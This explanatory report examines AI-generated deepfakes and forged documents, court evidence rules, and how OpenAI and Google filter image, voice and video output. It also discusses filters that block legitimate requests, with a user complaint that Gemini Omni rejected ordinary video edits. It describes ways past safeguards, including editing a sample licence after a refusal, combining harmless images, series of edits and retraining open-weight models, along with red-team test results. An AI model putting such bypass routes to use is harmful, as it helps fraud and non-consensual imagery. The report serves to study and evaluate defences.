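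The argument is strong for Grok on X, because the Commission had the power to act against a very large platform and the duty to assess risks before launching a feature was meant for this situation. Data protection law may reach further than the ban. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European authorities treated Grok's pictures as potentially unlawful uses of personal data. That reasoning can apply to a fake bikini picture, whereas the ban as worded covers only pictures showing intimate parts or explicit activity. Unless regulators read "intimate parts" broadly, much of what Grok posted in January might not have broken the ban even if it had been in force. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, and its consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

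The case for the ban is stronger outside X. The Digital Services Act's toughest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but Shultz and colleagues write that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. Existing rules also tend to act after publication and rely on victims to search for the images and report them. A ban on the tool can apply before anyone uses it, and can cover a chatbot's app that makes images in private, even if no platform hosts them. A regulator would also have a simpler question to answer than whether a company properly assessed its "systemic risks".

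An anonymous operator abroad can ignore the ban as easily as it ignores removal requests. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to place duties on the businesses such sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They also want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. Covering open-weight misuse is difficult because, under the clause on technical modification, a developer may not be responsible when someone else substantially retunes its model to undress people, and that person may be impossible to find.

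## Are fabricated documents and recordings undermining evidence?

Forged evidence, unlike a sexual deepfake, does harm only if someone believes it. Many institutions make forgeries easier to pass off by accepting a picture in place of the original. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives four examples: people prove their identity with a photo of a passport, banks accept photos of cheques for deposit, employers reimburse expenses based on photos of receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photos.

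These institutions never assumed that forgery was impossible, only that it took too much effort to be worthwhile for a small sum. Suppose an employer spends £10 of staff time confirming each receipt with the shop, and the average receipt is for £40. If a share $p$ of the receipts is fake, checking every one pays for itself only when:

$$40p > 10, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 25\%$$

When faking a receipt took an hour in Photoshop, hardly anyone would do it for £40, so the employer could sensibly skip the check. With an image generator, it takes a prompt of a sentence or two, so $p$ is likely to rise. But $p$ could rise a long way before checking every receipt made sense, so the employer may do better to check a few at random and accept some fraud.

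### From coffee receipts to passports

The current wave of fakes began in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o and users found that it could write legible text. In Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), a reporter asked the tool for a receipt for two coffees from the chain Philz. The first version had no logo and an invented address, but further prompting made it more believable. TechSpot describes early receipts that looked too crisp and had odd spacing or faulty sums, and suggests that a forger could add stains in Photoshop. An OpenAI spokesperson said fake receipts might be useful for teaching financial literacy.

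The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed fake flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and prescriptions, all made with that model. It also warned that the volume of fakes could overwhelm checks even if detection rates stayed constant. If a reviewer catches 90% of fakes, an increase from ten fakes to 1,000 raises the number missed from one to 100.

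A year later, a reporter for The Atlantic tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 about a week after its release. *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, says the reporter made more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort, including opioid prescriptions, vaccination cards, tax forms, bank alerts, identity cards and passports. Google's image tools also produced fakes, but the reporter found OpenAI's better at documents and screenshots.

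Many of the images had small errors. The handwriting on the prescriptions looked as if it had been done with a tablet stylus, and the map on a fake Uber receipt showed a car crossing water where there is no bridge. Reasoning before drawing should help a model with arithmetic, but one shop receipt had the right total for the items and the wrong state tax, an error anyone with a calculator could find.

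The Atlantic's article mentions no refusals, although OpenAI prohibits using its products for fraud. In TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, ChatGPT refused when the reporter asked for a fake driving licence "just for fun". The Atlantic's reporter got a licence by having ChatGPT edit a sample image from the Washington, D.C., licensing department's website. That approach may explain why the request succeeded, but so could a difference in the model or its filters.

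### A convincing picture is not always a valid document

In April 2026, a realistic picture of a cheque from India's UCO Bank, made with Images 2.0, spread on social media and caused alarm about fraud. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* (2026) records that no harm occurred. However realistic the picture, a cheque pays out only if the account exists, contains enough money and belongs to someone who authorised the payment.

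Other documents also have an issuer who can confirm them. The Atlantic's reporter had ChatGPT update an old boarding pass but expected the bar code to fail at the airport. A pharmacist can call the doctor named on a prescription, and a seller can check their bank account instead of trusting a screenshot of the transfer. These checks work equally well whether an image generator or a skilled forger made the fake.

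Image generators are more dangerous where people look at a document but don't check it. The reporter thought the fake licence might satisfy a hotel receptionist who accepts a photo of an identity card. In a phishing scam, a fake Uber receipt only has to worry someone enough that they click a link to "report" the trip, and few people would study the map first. The Atlantic also cites an OpenAI report on scammers who posed as lawyers and used an older image model to make a bar association membership card. This is a case of actual use, though a client could have found out the card was fake by asking the association about the lawyer.

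A photograph of a dented car is harder to verify than a cheque because there is no issuer to confirm it. The insurer can ask for the original file or more pictures, but sending someone to see the car is the most reliable test, and that costs far more than looking up a cheque.

### What insurers have found

British insurers' totals for detected fraud are poor evidence about AI because they cover every kind of false claim. *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* cites an Association of British Insurers figure of more than £1.16 billion in false claims in one year. Exaggerated losses accounted for £466 million of this, and someone can exaggerate a loss just by writing down a larger number.

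The article counts more than 96,500 fraud-related claims, while Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* gives 98,400 cases. The total value rose by 2% and the number of claims by 12%, so the average false claim became smaller:

$$\frac{1.02}{1.12} \approx 0.91$$

Cheap forgery could explain the fall of about 9% by making small claims worth faking. But insurers would see the same fall if they had become better at catching small frauds, so the figures don't show whether forgery is the cause.

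Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, totalling £233 million, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). Fraudsters were using AI to fake accident scenes, alter documents and exaggerate damage. The total was a record for Aviva, but the figure includes brands the company had acquired from Direct Line.

Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71% from 2024, according to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. In one type of case, a claimant changed the number plate in a picture of a damaged car to claim twice. In another, someone added damage to the back of a vehicle "in photoshop", so at least some of this was ordinary image editing, despite the article's title.

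Fake insurance policies were spreading before the current image models. In "ghost broking", criminals sell worthless insurance, often to young drivers. Insurance Business reports that Britain's Insurance Fraud Bureau recorded a 52% rise in these cases between 2022 and 2024. GPT-4o's image generator came out in 2025, so it cannot have caused that rise, although it may now make fake policies easier to produce.

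In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were driving a rise in fraud with digital media. Verisk sells data and analysis to insurers, and its survey measures opinion rather than cases. Among consumers, 55% of Generation Z and 49% of millennials said they were at least somewhat likely to bend the rules by slightly altering a picture or document for a claim, compared with 12% of baby boomers. Some of them may never do it, but AI tools might let people add a scratch to a photo of a car door when they would never have learned Photoshop to do so.

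Evidence about other kinds of claims is more scattered. The Atlantic says expense fraud with fake receipts is rising but gives no figure. For identity checks, the main evidence is still the demonstration of the ProKYC kit.

Together, this is good evidence that people submit altered images to insurers, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many used AI. Total fraud is also hard to estimate from detected fraud, because the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be caught.

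### How a recording gets into court

Before a jury in an American federal court sees a photograph or recording, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low threshold, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. If a judge suspects that a video is fake but a reasonable jury could believe the witness who vouches for it, the video passes this test and the jury decides whether it is genuine.

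Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, said that under current law a party can answer a credible charge that a video is fabricated with a witness who recognises the people in it. That testimony, he said, is enough to send the video to the jury (minutes attached to Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

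This made more sense when it was hard to fake a recording of someone. A good deepfake has the right face and voice, so an honest witness may recognise both. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same speaker as the real one about 80% of the time. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a paper that questions the unstated premise behind these rules that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least recognise when they can't.

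### Mendones and other cases

The best-documented attempt to use deepfakes as evidence is the California case Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a housing dispute. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, submitted video testimony and asked the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. According to EDRM, Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine exhibits. Two of them supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas. In those two, her face lacked expression and the video looped, whereas another exhibit appeared to show her in a real interaction.

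Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge's description of a speaker who talked in a monotone, didn't pause where one would expect and used odd words. Her mouth also didn't match her speech. The judge then examined the file's metadata, the stored information about how it was made. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's own AI features require iOS 18 and a much newer phone, so they couldn't explain the strange footage if the metadata was accurate.

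According to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*, the court dismissed the case with prejudice on 9 September 2025, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. In November, the judge refused to reconsider. The plaintiffs had no lawyers, although TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* says that lawyers submitted the video.

The existing rules worked in Mendones, but the fakes were poor. The judge noticed them by eye and could compare them with what looked like a genuine recording of the same woman. A convincing deepfake might never have prompted the judge to check the metadata.

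Other courts have disagreed about what to do when a party suggests that a recording is a deepfake. Capra told the committee about a New York appeals court that excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had properly authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was making people prove their recordings were not fake. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge.

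*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. The rule-making committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

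That survey, by the research arm of the federal courts, found few deepfake disputes. Of 931 federal judges who responded, 15 had dealt with a claim that a photograph, video or recording was a deepfake:

$$\frac{15}{931} \approx 1.6\%$$

Most of the 15 had seen it only once. The survey counted accusations, some of which may have been false, and it would have missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

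Searches of case law can miss disputes too. Testimony published by U.S. Courts cites a November 2025 committee memo that found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence. The court had ruled in Mendones two months earlier, but lawyers often use "reported" to mean published in the official law reports, which leave out many trial court rulings.

### Would new rules help?

The federal committee has drafted two rules for different problems. Rule 707 covers evidence that openly comes from AI, such as a facial recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. It would require the same proof of reliability as expert testimony. The committee published a version in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee held back a revised draft for further study. Bloomberg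 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), sets out a two-step test for deepfakes. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

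The second step would make the biggest difference. Under Rule 901, a witness can get a video to the jury just by recognising someone in it, but according to the draft's explanatory note, that testimony would not usually meet the higher standard. Capra said the New York and Virginia cases would both have come out differently if the draft had been in force.

Furman gave three reasons for treating deepfakes differently from older forgeries: deepfakes are easy to make, they are hard to detect, and a video of someone committing a crime can have an outsized effect on a jury. Some scholars have wanted to go further. In 2024, Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reported that the law professor Rebecca Delfino had proposed letting judges, rather than juries, decide whether evidence is authentic.

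Opponents on the committee replied that judges have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and that anyone who submits a deepfake commits a crime. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, warned that a special rule could encourage deepfake accusations, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks the current rules can mostly deter and detect AI forgeries. He thinks the real gap is that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

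Shapiro also asked how a challenger could present enough evidence to pass the first step if nobody can detect a deepfake. Capra suggested looking beyond the picture itself. Brinsa reports that Capra's September memo lists eight possible grounds for suspicion, most of which concern the file's history or the surrounding facts. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Courts can use these clues even if fakes become visually perfect, but the person challenging a recording may not have access to the original file or the device that made it.

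The opponents are right that the known cases are few, but their argument that the existing rules suffice is weaker. Those rules let a judge punish a forger after discovering the fake, but Rule 901 doesn't require the judge to exclude a recording that is probably fake. Waiting for more cases also prolongs a slow process. Furman said in May that the deepfake rule could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer, and the committee chose to wait another year.

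The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, OpenAI's policy counsel, told members she did not believe science would ever provide a method for detecting AI images. She knows the problem well from working on systems to label such images, but her statement was a prediction. The draft was still unapproved after the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

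Canada has moved faster, partly by explaining existing law instead of replacing it. The Canadian Judicial Council's October guidance, which isn't binding, is meant to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Ontario is going further for civil cases with formal rules on AI-generated evidence, and a committee expected to have the text in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

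### When the genuine recording is called a fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in a 2018 paper on deepfakes. They argued that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, liars will find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. Their five survey experiments, published in 2024, involved more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Falsely claiming misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. But it worked mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and was largely ineffective when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate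 current video generators, so people may now be more willing to doubt a video.

Lawyers were making such claims before generative video was good. In Lee v. City of Troy, a 2021 New York case cited in the draft deepfake rule, a defence lawyer told the jury without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, but the court overturned the judgment because of unsupported remarks like this. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that in R. v. Medow, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

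In both cases the court insisted on evidence, and the first step of the draft American rule would also require more than a bare accusation. That protects people with genuine recordings, but it could hurt a real victim of a fake who cannot afford a forensic expert. A parent without a lawyer in a custody dispute might know that a recording is false but be able to offer only a denial.

Outside court, nobody has to give a reason for calling something fake. An insurer can delay a genuine claim because the photograph looks suspicious, and an employer can refuse a genuine receipt. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study mistook about half of the real receipts for fakes, so honest people could often face such doubts. They can more easily prove a payment if the shop or bank still has its own record of it.

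## How do developers filter images, voice and video, and what do they report?

To make a fake receipt or a sexual picture with ChatGPT or Gemini, a user has to get past the developer's safeguards. Some are part of the model, which may decline a request in words (a model-level refusal). Others are separate programs around the model that block the request or the result (a system-level refusal). OpenAI acknowledges in the system cards for both of its 2026 image models that, without safeguards, their added realism could allow more convincing deepfakes.

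### From training data to suspended accounts

The first safeguard is filtering the training data, which OpenAI does for Images 2.5 to reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. A model trained on few examples of something is usually worse at generating it, though it can sometimes still do so by combining subjects it learned separately.

Developers then train the model to handle harmful requests. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 tries to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, which OpenAI calls a "safe completion". For example, someone who asks for a picture of a politician being beaten up might get one of the politician giving a speech.

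Developers next check the request. For Images 2.5, a language model reads the text before the image generator receives it. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, because "make this more revealing" is harmless with a photograph of a shop window but not with one of a classmate. The second model also inspects the finished image before the user sees it.

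The last layer is account monitoring, which can find patterns that no single request reveals. A user who asks for one blank bank letter could be doing a design exercise, but a user who asks for 50 with different names probably isn't. OpenAI describes this layer mainly for biological misuse. AI models and human reviewers check past conversations, and the company suspends some accounts. A suspended user can open another account or buy a stolen one, so monitoring mostly makes misuse slower and more expensive.

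### Why each medium needs a different check

A filter can check text as the model writes it and stop the answer after any word. It can't check an image until the image is nearly complete, because a half-finished diffusion image is still partly noise. The delay does little harm, since the user is already waiting for the image and nobody sees it in the meantime.

Image filters also need to check the text inside images. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine infographics that Images 2.0 had made about dangerous substances such as toxins. In limited cases, the expert found them accurate enough to potentially help a novice. A filter that checked only the chatbot's written replies would have missed instructions inside a picture, so OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images.

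Live speech leaves much less time for filtering. The voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) can listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user to finish a turn. Holding back each answer until a filter had checked all of it would disrupt the conversation. A filter that runs during the speech can cut off a harmful sentence, but the listener will already have heard the beginning.

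Video is the hardest to check. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames. Suppose a filter examined each one separately and wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless clip would be:

$$1 - 0.999^{360} \approx 30\%$$

The real figure would be lower because mistakes would cluster in neighbouring frames, which look alike. Checking only some frames reduces false alarms but can miss something that appears briefly. The filter must also consider picture and sound together. Footage of a mayor at a desk and a voice announcing that a polling station has closed are each harmless alone, but together they could make a fake official announcement.

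### OpenAI's test of Images 2.0

For the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. It let the model generate the images, and an automated grader judged each one ten times to reach a consensus. OpenAI then checked which of the rule-breaking images its filters would have caught. Thinking mode produced so few of these images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

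| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Bad images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Bad images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Bad images caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Bad images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

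The model made far fewer bad images in thinking mode, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them. This is likely because the model had already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving ambiguous ones that are also hard to filter. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so a person making these requests would have had about the same chance of getting a bad image in either mode.

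Using two checks helps most when they make different mistakes. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the bad images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If those mistakes were unrelated, both would miss:

$$0.127 \times 0.228 \approx 2.9\%$$

They actually missed 3.9%, so some images were hard for both, but the second check still removed most of what the first let through.

### Images 2.5 and a handful of unsafe pictures

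The Images 2.5 card covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and compares them with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Each prompt has one of three outcomes. "Safe generation" means the model produced an acceptable image despite the prompt. "Unsafe generation blocked" means the filters stopped the request and the user saw no image. "Unsafe generation presented" means the user saw an unsafe image.

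The three shares add up to 100%. For Sunburst they were 77.0%, 21.9% and 1.09%. OpenAI marks a higher blocked share as better, but a fall in that column is no loss if the model is making safe images instead, as happened here. The last column is the best measure of failure:

| Policy area | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
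| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Both new models did better than Images 2.0 overall but worse on wrongdoing. None of the differences in this column was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard, which requires a probability below 5% that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

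The card gives percentages without counts, but the wrongdoing figures are consistent with 6, 7 and 8 unsafe images out of 245 prompts. The sexual content figures are consistent with 4, 1 and 2 out of 193, and the drop to zero for extremism is consistent with a change of one image out of 39.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only those where the outcomes differ. If the systems are equally safe, each differing prompt is like a coin toss. The smallest possible probability for $n$ such prompts comes when they all favour the same system:

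$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If the models differ on five prompts, all in the same direction, $p = 6.25\%$, so significance requires at least six. The old model produced four unsafe sexual images and Sunburst produced one, so the strongest possible result is three differing prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. That gives $p = 25\%$, so even a three-quarters reduction can't be significant with counts this small. OpenAI describes the increases as minor regressions that are not statistically significant. By the same standard, the card doesn't establish that any of the reductions are real.

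The card's categories also make it hard to judge fraud or impersonation. It has no separate row for forged documents, and it puts "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious figures and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Forgery can also be easy even when the rate of unsafe images is low, as when The Atlantic's reporter made more than 100 fraudulent images with Images 2.0. A grader may reasonably treat a picture of a receipt as harmless, since the fraud happens when somebody submits it.

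### What an adversarial test can predict

OpenAI warns that these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 were as bad as those in the test, 10 million requests would include 10,000 of them, and with Sunburst's 1.09% failure rate, about 109 unsafe images would get through. If the share were one in 100, about 1,090 would get through. The card doesn't give the share, so readers can't estimate from the test how many harmful images people make.

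The test also understates what a persistent person can do. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, 50 attempts would give:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0109)^{50} \approx 42\%$$

Real attempts are not independent. Some prompts will never work, account monitoring may stop the user, and a person can reword a failed request, which a fixed test set doesn't capture. The figures are useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. For Images 2.0, OpenAI reported that 0.87% of images got through in the April card and 1.64% of prompts in the September card, because it measured the rate differently.

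### What Google held back from Gemini Omni

Google gives less information about how well its filters work, but it has withheld more of its model's abilities. On its product page, Google DeepMind lists human and automated evaluations of Omni, test attacks by specialists outside the development team, and safety reviews before release, but gives no results. The main ability Google withheld at launch was editing people's speech in a video.

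Google had apparently still not released speech editing by early December 2026. It ruled the feature out in its guide to version 1.1, and Oberoi's account of version 1.2 in November doesn't mention it. Withholding the feature is a stronger safeguard than filtering it, because users can't get around a missing function with a clever prompt. But it also means a film-maker can't use Omni to correct one misspoken word.

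Google does let people use their own voices through avatars, but they must first record a series of numbers. The account owner must also turn their head on camera, in a quiet place with no other people or pictures of faces in the background, according to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*. Google and its human reviewers may use the recordings to verify that a real person is giving permission. In the Gemini app, users must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, and the feature is unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*.

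This should stop someone from making an avatar out of a colleague's conference talk. It is less certain to stop a skilled fraudster, because the ProKYC kit already defeats similar head-turning checks at banks, though no known case shows the kit working on Google's avatars. A user who withdraws consent can delete the recordings, but videos already made with the avatar remain.

The avatar check protects a person's voice better than their face. In Omni 1.1, a developer can upload a three-second clip of a person and ask the model to put them in a new scene. Omni ignores the clip's sound, and Google's guide doesn't mention a consent recording for this feature. Google bars images of "certain recognizable people", which protects celebrities more than private individuals. In Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, it also bars uploads of images containing minors, but the guide lists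 no such ban elsewhere. The filters on prompts and finished video still apply, though they can't detect whether the person in the clip consented.

### Consent for a voice

GPT-4o could imitate a voice it heard, and in rare cases during testing it unintentionally answered in something like the user's own voice, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*. Older systems that chained separate programs did not have this risk, because the program that produced speech received only a transcript and had no recording of the user to imitate.

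OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices and built a separate classifier to detect output in any other voice. This is simpler than judging whether a voice belongs to a real person, because the classifier only has to compare the output with a few known voices.

That approach works less well when customers can choose the voices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices for developers. A check against approved voices can still prevent the model from drifting into another voice, but it doesn't show whether the customer had permission to add a voice. Permission has to be checked when the customer creates the voice.

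Voice-cloning services face the same problem. In the weakest consent check, customers tick a box to confirm they have the right to use a recording, which a fraudster can also do. A stronger check is to have the speaker read a newly chosen sentence and compare that voice with the sample. A fraudster can't use an old interview, because it won't contain the sentence. They could generate the sentence with a different cloning service, but they would then already have a clone good enough for a phone call. The check therefore protects people mainly from users who don't have access to a less careful service.

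Stronger checks can also exclude people with a good reason to clone a voice. Someone who can no longer speak because of illness may want a synthetic voice based on old recordings, but can't read out a new sentence to pass the check. A service could let a doctor or relative vouch for them, but a fraudster could try to exploit that exception.

### When filters block the wrong people

The same conflict affects images and video. A cartoonist may want to show a president in prison, and a journalist may need a mock scam message to illustrate a warning. A breast surgeon needs realistic pictures of scars, and artists have long drawn nudes. A filter can analyze the request and the image, but it can't verify the user's purpose, so asking for one helps only if the user answers truthfully.

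Even a small increase in false alarms can affect many people. Suppose 10,000 out of 10 million requests are harmful, and a developer tightens a filter so that it catches 98% of the harmful ones instead of 96%, while its false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. The filter now stops 200 more harmful requests but blocks about 50,000 more legitimate ones, or 250 for each additional harmful request stopped. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff for child abuse images, but not for unflattering political cartoons. A developer therefore needs different thresholds for different subjects, and OpenAI runs extra evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors.

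Neither of OpenAI's image cards shows how often its filters block legitimate requests, because the "blocked" column covers only attempts to break the rules. OpenAI also includes religious satire in a list of content that "should be protected against", so some satire may be blocked by policy rather than by mistake.

There is little direct evidence about Omni. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unexplained Rejections of Simple Video Edits by Gemini Omni Flash*, a user complains that the model often rejected attempts to replace a character in a video using a reference image. The user couldn't tell whether the cause was a safety filter, a technical limit or an error. One complaint can't establish how common this is, but it does show why filtering is difficult, since the same edit can produce an ordinary film effect or a deepfake. Explaining each refusal would help honest users, but it would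 also help others work out how to change their requests to get past the filter.

Developers have both loosened and tightened their rules on images of real people. With its DALL·E models, OpenAI tried to prevent any image of a public figure. In its 2025 addendum for GPT-4o's image generator, it began allowing images of adult public figures, with restrictions on content such as sexual or violent images, and let them opt out. This gave satirists more freedom, but public figures had to find out about the policy and opt out themselves. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's edits to images of real people after users had used it to undress them. A rule about what an image shows leaves more room for satire than a rule about who is in it, but it depends more on how accurately the filter classifies the content.

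### What open-weight models leave out

Most of these safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. The developer then can't filter prompts, monitor the finished images, suspend an account or require a spoken consent check. If the developer packages a filter with the model, the user can delete it or switch it off.

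Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and the user can weaken those too. Further training can undo the model's training to refuse requests. Filtering the original training data is more durable because the user has to supply the missing material, but a person who wants fake nudes of a classmate can find both sexual images and photographs of the classmate. The developer also can't recall copies people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI or Google can tighten a filter on a hosted model for every user at once.

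A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can add the missing layers. Its customers are then subject to its rules, which may be stricter or looser than the original developer's. Closed products can still prevent much casual misuse, since many people won't install and retrain a model after ChatGPT refuses a request. But they offer little protection against someone who already has a suitable model on their computer.

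## Do independent tests find weaker safeguards for media than for text?

Most independent tests find that AI systems produce harmful images more readily than harmful text, but none of the main tests compares the two under equal conditions. Evidence on video is more limited. Voice assistants have so far done about as well as text chatbots, while voice-cloning services have had weak checks.

### What UniSAFE measured

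The broadest of these tests is UniSAFE, which Lee and colleagues published in March 2026. It contains 6,802 requests across seven tasks. Four tasks ask the model to produce an image from a written description, by editing a picture, by combining two pictures, or through a series of edits. The other three ask for text in response to a written request, a picture of written instructions, or a picture with a question.

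The researchers began with short phrases for things a model shouldn't produce, such as a forged diploma. With help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, they expanded each phrase into a target, which describes one forbidden picture or text. They then wrote a version of each target for every task in its group. There were 781 image targets and 1,226 text targets:

$$(781 \times 4) + (1{,}226 \times 3) = 6{,}802$$

All four image tasks therefore aim at the same forbidden pictures, so differences between them should mostly reflect how the user asked.

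Three AI models judged the results, scoring a refusal 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately risky one 2 and a highly risky one 3. The attack success rate is averaged over the judges and weighted so that each category of harm counts equally. Three people also rated a sample, and their average scores correlated at 0.96 with the AI judges' scores.

| Task | GPT-5 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
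| Text to image | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Image editing | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Image composition | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Series of edits | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text to text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Image to text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text and image to text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 averaged about 30% on the image tasks and 8% on the text tasks, while Gemini averaged 48% and 33%. (The paper's appendix gives GPT-5's image average as 32.97%, but that number matches Gemini's text average.)

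How the two systems refuse may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 usually declined text requests with written refusals, which suggests that much of this behavior came from its training. For images, both systems refused only when a filter blocked the request or the generated image. Gemini relied mainly on such filters for text too, and its gap between images and text is smaller than GPT-5's.

### Harmful pictures made from harmless parts

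Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician and another of an arrest, then asks the model to combine them. Both photographs may be genuine and the instruction is ordinary, but the result is a fake image of the politician being arrested. A filter that checks each photograph and the text separately would pass all three.

A series of edits can cause the same problem, because each instruction makes a small change and only the final picture is harmful. The safeguard has to check the whole conversation or the finished picture. Even then, it may need information showing that the arrest never happened.

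GPT-5's results support this explanation. It produced harmful images for 34.8% of composition requests and 26.4% of plain text-to-image requests, although both kinds of request aimed at the same targets. Gemini's results support it only in part. Its rate was higher for editing and for series of edits than for text-to-image requests (44.0%), but not for composition (43.5%).

Gemini's average risk score was higher for composition, at 1.62 compared with 1.32. But a refusal scores 0 and a harmless picture scores 1, so the average rises when a system refuses less often, even if it makes no more harmful pictures.

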